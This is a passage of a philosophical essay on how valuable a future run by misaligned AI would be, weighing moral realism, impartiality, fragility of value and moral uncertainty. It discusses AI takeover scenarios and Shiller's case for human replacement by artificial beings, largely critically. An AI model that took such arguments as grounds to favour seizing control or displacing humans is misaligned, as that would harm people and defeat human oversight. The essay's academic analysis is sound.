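A few people have put numbers on the comparison. Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked effective altruists which argument for existential risk from AI he should answer. One participant in the discussion valued aligned AI at 100% and unaligned AI at 15% if built the next day, and aligned AI at 50% and unaligned AI at 25% if built in a hundred years.

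The 15% figure compares two AIs built at the same time, but the 25% figure does not. The later unaligned AI produces half as much value as an aligned AI built in the same year. The participant had not thought much about the exact figures, and explained the drop in value over a century by a special concern for people alive now and for their communities and present values. An impartial realist can't share that reason, so these estimates are little help in working out how much value the realist should expect.

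Another participant guessed that AI systems which took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control, while aliens would achieve 50–90%. The first participant found this bizarre, because AI systems learn from human data and aliens don't. One reason for the lower estimate is that it covers only AI systems that have seized power, which suggests that their training failed to give them the values people intended.

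These percentages are relative to a future with aligned AI or human control, so they aren't retained values. If humans would achieve a tenth of what is possible, an AI-run future 15% as good would have a retained value of 0.015.

In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked people who work on AI alignment whether a misaligned AI would create a world that "rounds to zero" by their values. The commenter who put the value of AI control at a ninth answered that misaligned AI would be considerably better than nobody ever making much use of the distant galaxies. But the commenter thought it would probably be somewhat worse than no civilisation from Earth spreading into space, because aliens might use those galaxies instead.

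Whether this second judgement is right depends on the ratio and on how many of our galaxies aliens would otherwise reach. Suppose aliens would get as much value from each galaxy as humans would, and the AI would get half as much. The AI's future is then worse than leaving space alone if aliens would eventually reach more than half of our galaxies. If the AI got only 15% as much value, its future would be worse if aliens would eventually reach more than 15% of them. We know very little about how common aliens are, so we can't say whether they would pass either threshold.

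The commenter also attributed perhaps half of the AI's value to acausal trade, in which civilisations that can never communicate cooperate by predicting one another's choices. Someone else replied that the expected value of misaligned AI controlling the universe was probably negative, partly because they were more concerned about suffering.

### Is misaligned takeover worth zero?

MacAskill groups misaligned takeover with the futures of roughly zero value. The introduction to *Better Futures* doesn't argue for this grouping, and the classification of moral views gives it only limited support. On a linear view, agents who don't aim at the best use of resources will probably get a small share of the possible value, but this applies to humans as well as AI, and common-sense utopia scores only 10⁻²². The grouping also depends on the claim that futures run by AI with alien goals are worth very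 little compared with typical human-run ones. Greenblatt's argument that almost all value comes from deliberate effort could support this claim, if humans would make more of that effort than the AI would.

In his main argument, which doesn't depend on the grouping, MacAskill compares the gain from making survival certain with the gain from making the future as good as possible if humanity survives. He supposes, using figures close to his own views, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the possible value. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the possible value, while making the surviving future perfect would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

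If the other 20% consists entirely of alien-run futures worth 0.05, preventing them would gain only 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.01, so improving the human-run future would gain 72 times as much. If they were worth −0.1 because of suffering, preventing them would gain 0.04, and the factor would fall to 18. Rounding the value of a takeover to zero therefore understates MacAskill's case if AI systems would create some value, and overstates it if they would do harm.

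The grouping fits better with the idea that futures divide sharply into excellent and nearly worthless ones. Bostrom used a similar idea to support the rule of thumb that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi reject both the idea and the rule.

One argument for the picture is that any reasonably good civilisation would eventually become a near-best one. If a score of 0.01 were enough to start that process, both futures in the earlier example would end up near 1, and their present aims would hardly matter. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. An AI with alien goals could protect those goals in the same way, so the reply applies at least as strongly to an AI as to a human dictator.

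Uncertainty also makes the division less sharp. If we think it fairly likely that futures fall into two groups and fairly likely that they vary continuously in value, their expected value varies continuously too, unless the best futures would be far better if there are two groups.

Someone who accepts a sharp division may still not put all human-run futures on the good side. Neyman estimates a 75% chance of no AI takeover and, if there is none, a 20% chance that the future goes extremely well. He thinks futures that are good but not great have comparatively little value. His figures imply a 60% chance of a human-run future that falls short of greatness and a 25% chance of AI takeover, so a low-value future is more likely to be run by humans than by AI systems.

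### Shiller's case for replacement

If even a happy human future falls far short of the best possible future, someone might conclude that humans should let beings who would do better replace them. The philosopher Derek Shiller defended a version of this conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017).

1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
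2. We may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose.
3. Such beings could have better lives than humans would have with the same resources.
4. So we should bring about our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

Shiller's argument doesn't support handing the future to AI systems with alien goals. The artificial beings in it have good lives because their makers choose traits that allow it. Their future is also still human-run, since humans choose them as successors.

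Step 4 also assumes that humans and their successors must compete for the same planet. A partial handover, like the one that would reserve nearby space for present values, would let humans keep the solar system. If value is linear in resources, this would lose about 10⁻²² of the possible value. Even a small doubt about whether the new beings feel anything would outweigh that loss.

On a bounded view where the maximum value is 1 and common-sense utopia gets 0.8, replacement could add at most 0.2. A 25% chance that the successors' lives are worth nothing would limit the expected value of replacement to 0.75, so keeping the human future would be better.

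## Whether realism or impartiality does the work

Shiller's case for replacement assumes that the welfare of artificial beings counts as much as our own. His argument is the same whether that is an objective fact or just an attitude some people have. The realist's objection to Yudkowsky also relies on equal concern for every mind, but combines it with realism from the start. To find out which of the two produces the judgments about a future's value, we can hold the future fixed and change only the metaethics.

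### Four views of one future

Suppose Barnett's paperclip makers are exactly as happy as the members of a human civilisation of the same size. Sidgwick was a hedonist as well as an impartial realist, so he would have to call the two civilisations equally good.

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart was impartial but not a realist. In *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1973), he defended utilitarianism but held that moral claims express attitudes rather than state facts. He was writing for people who feel a general benevolence towards all mankind, or perhaps towards all sentient beings. Someone who felt benevolence towards all sentient beings would care about the makers' happiness as much as Sidgwick would.

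Bernard Williams, who wrote the reply to Smart in the same book, later defended a human-centred view in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006 after his death. He rejected the charge that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. Racists who have to justify themselves usually look for some further reason, such as a supposed difference in intelligence, whereas "she's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. Williams also denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which anything is important, and he thought we can act on the fact that humans matter to us without one.

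Williams imagined fair-minded and well-informed aliens who come to Earth and conclude that the world would be better without us. Some people might find the aliens' case convincing, and Williams thought the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?" He was still concerned about animals, since compassion and a hatred of cruelty are among the things humans care about. So he could have objected to suffering among the paperclip makers and still refused to accept them as our replacements.

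A realist can also be human-centred. Some followers of Aristotle, for example, hold that human nature objectively determines what a good life is. For each combination, the table gives an example of who holds it and a verdict on the happy paperclip makers.

| | Impartial | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|
| **Realist** | Sidgwick: as good as the equally happy human civilisation | An Aristotelian who accepts no standard of a good life except human nature: worth little, because nobody lives a human life |
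| **Subjectivist** | Smart: as good as the equally happy human civilisation, for anyone whose benevolence extends to all sentient beings | Williams: no substitute for a human future, because the people and projects that matter to us are gone |

The verdict on a future run by AI with alien goals is nearly the same under subjectivism as under realism, but it changes completely if we take a human-centred view instead of an impartial one. Barnett, who isn't a realist, likewise needed only impartiality for his argument about alignment.

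Impartiality has this effect only because we stipulated that the makers are happy and chose two philosophers who value happiness. If we replaced the makers with Bostrom's uninhabited society, Sidgwick and Smart would both say it has no value. Moore, like Sidgwick, accepted objective and impartial goods, but he thought an unseen world could have some value, so the difference between them here comes from their theories of the good.

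### Why realists face fragility too

Realism could still matter if value were fragile only for subjectivists. Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) ties fragility to extreme optimisation and defines it in general terms, without mentioning humans. Under this definition, if two value systems, A and B, differ slightly, a future that someone optimises intensely for A will be low in value according to B.

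Suppose B is the true axiology and an AI wants A. If the definition describes how values behave in general, the AI's future will have little objective value. This is so even though the standard is objective, because a standard can be objective even if no one meets it.

We can also let A be human values. If the values that people would accept on reflection differ slightly from the true axiology, and people optimise for them intensely, a human-run future will also be nearly worthless. A subjectivist who defines the good as whatever humans value on reflection doesn't have this problem, since humans who successfully pursue those values can't be aiming at the wrong thing. This kind of subjectivism therefore widens the gap between human-run and alien-run futures, because the human-run future is worth more on this view, while the alien-run future may be just as bad on either view.

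The best general argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found comes from work on Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. In the "extremal" version, two value systems agree fairly well about ordinary options but not across the far larger range that a powerful optimiser searches. The optimiser's rating of an option is then no evidence of its true value, so we should expect the option it rates highest to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

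It matters a great deal whether the agreement really breaks down. Suppose an AI chooses from a billion arrangements of matter, that an average one is worth nothing, and that true value T and the AI's rating A follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions). If we measure both in standard deviations and the correlation between them is ρ, then an arrangement with rating a has an expected true value of

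E[T | A = a] = ρa

The highest rating among a billion is about 6. With a correlation of 0.9, the AI's favourite has an expected true value of about 5.4, while the best arrangement has a true value of about 6. So the AI gets 90% of the possible value, and searching more arrangements wouldn't reduce that share.

Now suppose that a thousand of the billion arrangements are strange. The AI gives them enormous and widely varying ratings that are unrelated to their true value. Nobody who tested the AI on ordinary cases would notice, because the correlation among the rest is still 0.9. But the AI will choose the strange arrangement with the highest rating, whose expected true value is zero.

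Values can thus be slightly wrong without being fragile, and we can't tell from the general argument which of these cases we are in. Carlsmith says that anyone who uses that argument needs to explain much more about when and why the correlation fails.

### Breadth, mildness and convergence

A realist could avoid fragility if the true axiology were broad, so that many different futures were nearly as good as the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill found few plausible views like this. Impartiality broadens an axiology in only one respect, by letting value occur in any sort of mind. A hedonist who adds up welfare doesn't care whose pleasure it is, but if the density argument is right, an AI with other aims will still miss most of the value possible on that view. A subjectivist with relaxed tastes could have a much broader standard than this hedonist.

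The argument also assumes that someone optimises intensely. Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track and then diverge. In everyday cases, nearly every system favours giving to the poor and forbids stealing from them. In extreme cases, he suggests, a utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer would have us all sing praises inside cubes of semiprecious stone.

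A civilisation with slightly wrong values might still do well if it never pursues them to extremes. In ordinary circumstances, an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly distorted idea of each would presumably act much like one that understood them correctly. Nobody knows how hard it would have to optimise before the difference became serious. Several competing powers might pursue their aims less intensely than a single ruler, but they might also agree on a joint plan and pursue it just as intensely.

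Mild optimisation would do little to improve a future run by agents with alien goals, though. Paperclips aren't close to anything humans want, so even a half-hearted effort to make them would produce few good things. On a linear view, a civilisation that pursues no goal very intensively will probably leave most of the possible value unrealised.

The remaining possible solution is convergence, in which agents who begin with different values come to agree after enough reflection. Whether they would agree is a separate question from whether realism is true. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that an antirealist follower of Kant and a naturalist realist could both predict that all humans will reach the same ideals, and disagree only about whether those ideals are the truth. A follower of Hume and a realist of another kind could both predict permanent disagreement.

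Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, asks whether most people with power would come to understand what is good and be motivated to pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this even for humans with superintelligent advisers. They argue that today's moral agreement is weak evidence of future agreement because people have done so little moral reflection. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

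Past moral progress is also weak evidence, partly because it often came from groups who campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't campaign for themselves, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. Still, after considering both convergence and compromise, MacAskill raised his estimate of the expected value of a surviving future from under 1% of what it might be to between 5% and 10%.

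Realism might seem to make convergence more likely. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes a thesis, defended by many philosophers, that moral realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among rational, open-minded and fully informed people. A realist who accepts this thesis should expect ideal reasoners, perhaps including AI systems, to agree about what is good.

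But agreeing about what is good isn't enough to make an AI pursue it. A paperclip maximiser could accept everything Sidgwick wrote and go on making paperclips, because it has no desire to do what is best. Some philosophers think nobody can sincerely judge something to be good without having some motivation to pursue it. They would say the machine doesn't really make moral judgements, but this wouldn't stop it making paperclips. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, says that reality "hits back" when an agent has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but nothing similar happens to an agent whose aims are bad.

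Moorhouse and MacAskill see a difficulty whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct moral view may be so alien that it doesn't motivate people. If it is false, people who start with different moral views are unlikely to arrive at the same very specific values.

### Whose attitudes confer value

Different versions of subjectivism imply very different things about futures run by AI with alien goals. If "valuable" means what we would value on reflection, the fragility of value follows fairly easily, at least if the AI ignores our values and those values are hard to satisfy. But the subjectivist then has to say who "we" are.

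Some of Carlsmith's friends favour the endless bliss that Yudkowsky thinks would destroy all value. If they would still favour it after reflection, they are effectively paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards. Carlsmith also wonders whether utilitarians would eventually split over slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, with some wanting "hedonium-1" and others "hedonium-2". If small differences in values are enough to ruin a future, each group should regard the other's future as a disaster. Taken far enough, this reasoning would lead you to trust only your present self, since falling in love or reading a book might change your values slightly.

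Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he thinks plenty of humans would do far better than paperclips. He argues that a defender of "human values" needs humans to agree on reflection, and that this is a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis nobody has properly defended. Someone who believes human values are close enough for humans to share a future should also ask whether some AI systems' values might be close enough too.

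Other subjectivists might hold that any valuer's attitudes make things valuable. Paperclips would then be valuable because their makers value them, and the makers' galaxy would be full of valuable things. Unlike desire theory, which concerns how well the makers' lives go, this view places the value in the paperclips themselves. Even a machine that felt nothing could therefore create a wonderful future, provided that such a machine can value things.

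The makers might still do badly on the scale of retained value. If every valuer's attitudes count, the best feasible future would presumably contain as many valuers as possible who value things that are very easy to provide, like the tiny minds that want two and two to make four. The makers would again be at a disadvantage because their tastes take more resources to satisfy. Under this kind of subjectivism, an alien-run future would therefore have a great deal of value in absolute terms, but this could be a tiny share of the value of the best feasible future.

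Another view, relativism, holds that things are only ever valuable *to* someone. On this view, the makers' future would be excellent to them and worthless to us, and there would be no further question about how good it is. It is easy to assume that Yudkowsky is a relativist.

### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

Yudkowsky set out his own account in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He distinguishes two ways of using an evaluative word. We can treat "right" as a function of two things, a judge and an act:

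Right(judge, act)

To apply this function, we look up the judge's standards and then assess the act by them. We can also treat "right" as a function of the act alone:

Right(act)

Yudkowsky uses the word in this second way, with the standards already part of the function. When he calls an act right, he means that it scores well on one enormous computation, which takes into account whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether there is justice, and much else. The computation also includes the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them, so he can be mistaken about what is right, and so could our ancestors when they approved of slavery. Nobody could write the whole computation down, though people use it all the time.

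Yudkowsky tests this account by imagining a pill that makes him want to kill people. Killing would still be wrong, because "right" doesn't refer to whatever his brain favours at the time. Because the standard is fixed, an AI couldn't make a universe of paperclips valuable by giving everyone a pill that made them love paperclips, as it could on a cruder subjectivism.

He compares rightness to remainders in arithmetic. If you divide 17 objects into groups of five, two are left over. The objects have no physical label reading "remainder 2", but the remainder is a fact about them and would still be one if our brains changed.

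Yudkowsky resists being called a relativist. He says that killing humans is simply wrong, whereas a relativist might say that it is right for a paperclip maximiser and wrong for us. The machine doesn't disagree with him, because it doesn't evaluate whether actions are right. He doesn't expect to persuade it, because he thinks no moral argument could move every possible mind. He imagines three people dividing a pie, one of whom is a psychopath who demands all of it. The fair division still gives each person a third, even if the psychopath doesn't accept it.

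A critic can reply that an alien species might have a word that guides their lives as "right" guides ours. That word would refer to the aliens' computation, and they could say just as truly that our conduct falls short of it. Nothing outside the two species would favour either standard, which is what many people mean by relativism. Yudkowsky could answer that which standard we ought to favour is itself a moral question, and that he can only answer it with the standard he has. The critic and Yudkowsky seem to agree about the facts here and to differ mostly over what counts as relativism.

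Yudkowsky doesn't hold the first premise of the subjectivist argument for fragility, that human attitudes determine what is valuable. If humans had never evolved, a happy alien's life could still be good by the computation he identifies with value. That computation is human only in that we find it in human brains. His pessimism about alien-run futures therefore has to come from what the computation contains and from his forecast of what AI systems would build.

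Yudkowsky and realists disagree most clearly about what would follow if objective morality turned out to be horrible. He imagines a great light in the sky announcing that pain is better than happiness and that we should kill babies. Even if such a light existed, he sees no moral reason to obey it. A realist who thinks moral facts don't depend on us at all has to allow that the facts might be this repugnant, however unlikely that seems.

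### The chance that we are wrong

On Yudkowsky's account, we may be wrong about a strange future because we haven't yet heard the right argument. A strong form of realism also allows that such a future might be wonderful even if no argument could ever convince us of it, so a realist can't be completely certain that a galaxy of paperclips is worthless.

Carlsmith's essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* considers how much this possibility should matter. Lewis believed in an objective moral order, which he called the Tao. He feared that people who stopped believing in it would use science to impose their own arbitrary preferences on every later generation. Carlsmith leans against realism, mainly because it is hard to see how we could know moral facts of this kind. But he thinks similar puzzles arise about our knowledge of mathematics and consciousness, so he doesn't rule realism out.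 If realism is true, he wants us to be able to notice. That is a reason to preserve our ability to investigate what is good, which we would lose if we handed the future to an AI that had no interest in the question.

The mere possibility that we are wrong gives us no reason to expect the AI's goals to be good, since the paperclips might just as well be terrible as wonderful. The realist needs evidence that our errors lie in a particular direction before we have reason to favour alien goals.

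Evolutionary debunking arguments are the most developed attempt to show that our values are unreliable. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce them with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You have lost your reason for holding the belief, though it might still be true by coincidence.

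Sharon Street made a similar argument about values in 2006. Natural selection strongly influenced our values by favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce. As far as we can tell, knowing objective truths about value would not have helped them do that. If such truths exist, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence.

If Street is right, the realist should be less confident that human values are correct, but her argument doesn't support any other values. Dale and Saad observe that an AI sensitive to such arguments would also have to consider how humans shaped its own values. If its goals came from an accident of training, that process is no more likely to have tracked moral truth than evolution was.

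Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a realist thinks that a human-run future has a retained value of 0.3 if human values are roughly correct and 0.01 if they aren't, and that an alien-run future has a retained value of 0.01 in both cases. If q is the probability that human values are roughly correct, the human-run future has an expected retained value of

0.3q + 0.01(1 − q)

This is 0.3 at q = 1, 0.155 at q = 0.5, and 0.039 at q = 0.1. As the realist's confidence in human values falls, the two futures get closer in value, but only because the human-run one gets worse. The argument would raise our estimate of an alien-run future only if we had separate reasons to think its rulers would find the moral truth and act on it.

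Some debunking arguments target particular values, and so favour some values over others. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolutionary explanations undermine egoistic values but not universal benevolence. They also cite François Jaquet, who argues that our preference for our own species is unjustified because it comes from tribal tendencies. Dale and Saad add that a bias against digital minds might be open to the same objection if it came from the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors.

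If these arguments work, they should move a human-centred realist towards impartiality. The paperclip makers' happiness would then count for more, but their goal of making paperclips would be no better supported. The arguments are also difficult to confine to the values one wants to reject. Natural selection is an obvious explanation for our conviction that pain is bad, since animals that avoid injury tend to leave more offspring. A hedonist can reply that we know pain is bad directly, by feeling it, but a debunker will say that evolution would have given us that impression whether or not pain was bad.

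Street gave up objective moral facts in favour of constructivism, rather than concluding that nothing is valuable. On constructivism, moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from the attitudes that moral thinkers have. Pointing out that other customs would have produced other rules of etiquette doesn't debunk the rules we have, because customs determine etiquette. If morality is similar, a species with a different evolutionary history would have different moral facts. That is a poor result for the impartial realist, who wanted one standard that applies to every mind. Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism is entirely safe from debunking either, since we might believe that morality depends on attitudes because of how we evolved.

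Dale and Saad would rather AI systems change their values too little in response to these arguments than too much. They compare our civilisation to a child with a long life ahead. The child can recover from mistakes, so the main thing is to avoid adopting goals that would destroy its future. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. If an argument persuaded one member to do something drastic, the parliament would then usually do nothing, and overseers could correct that later. Doubts about human values seem to call for the same caution about handing over the future, because nobody could reverse the decision if the doubts turned out to be misplaced.

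### Averaging across moral theories

We still have to judge alien-run futures while we are unsure which moral theory is correct. One common method is to weight each theory's verdict by our confidence in it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone has a credence of 0.3 in a theory on which an alien-run future has a retained value of 0.5, a credence of 0.3 in a theory that puts it at 0.1, and a credence of 0.4 in a theory that puts it at 0.01. The average is

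0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.184

More than four fifths of the total comes from the first theory, although the person thinks it is probably false. Dale and Saad mention a rival approach, My Favourite Theory, on which you follow the theory you find most credible, and that approach gives 0.01 here.

The figure of 0.184 also depends on our assumption that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three theories. We made this assumption by giving extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1 on every theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this choice is arbitrary. Each theory determines only the relative sizes of its own differences in value, so the theories don't determine how many units of value on one equal a unit on another.

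If pᵢ is our credence in theory i, vᵢ is the retained value it assigns and wᵢ is how much is at stake on that theory between extinction and the best feasible future, the combined retained value is

V = Σ pᵢwᵢvᵢ / Σ pᵢwᵢ

The next table keeps the same credences and retained values but changes the stakes.

| Stakes between extinction and the best feasible future | Combined retained value |
|---|---|
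| Equal on all three theories | 0.184 |
| 100 times higher on the theory that gives 0.5 | 0.490 |
| 100 times higher on the theory that gives 0.1 | 0.103 |
| 100 times higher on the theory that gives 0.01 | 0.014 |

The answer can therefore be close to what any one of the three theories implies, depending on an exchange rate that we don't know how to set.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the equal-stakes assumption because it would make an unbounded theory lose nearly all its influence over ordinary decisions just because the universe turned out to be big, which seems absurd. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unbounded theory, this made the best feasible future vastly better. If the best feasible future is always worth 1, then any fixed amount of good, such as one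 happy planet, becomes a billion times smaller on that theory's scale.

They find it more plausible to scale the theories so that the values of possible futures vary equally widely on each, or to compare theories in pairs and look for something both agree on. For example, two theories might treat suffering the same way and differ only over whether happiness has an upper limit. Both approaches make the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future larger on unbounded theories than on bounded ones. If the theory that gives 0.01 is the unbounded one, the combined value should then be below 0.184.

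The choice of scale matters even more when bad futures are possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option, which would probably lead to common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one that has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. They give equal credence to three theories, and under one of them the worst feasible future scores −10,000. The ambitious option is far worse than extinction if they treat the theories as having equal stakes, but much better than the safe option if they compare the theories in pairs.

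The same thing could happen to the illustrative average. Suppose we reduce the credence of 0.4 to 0.39 and give the remaining 0.01 to a theory on which the alien-run future's suffering gives it a retained value of −100. With equal stakes, the total falls from 0.184 to about −0.82, so the future comes out worse than extinction because of a theory that the person considers 99% likely to be false.

A subjectivist can also be unsure what she would value if she were wiser and better informed, and can average over the possibilities as a realist can. She may even find the problem of scale a little easier, since she can ask how much she would care about each outcome after reflection. A realist has to compare the stakes on the true theory with the stakes on false ones, and it isn't obvious what objective fact could settle that comparison.
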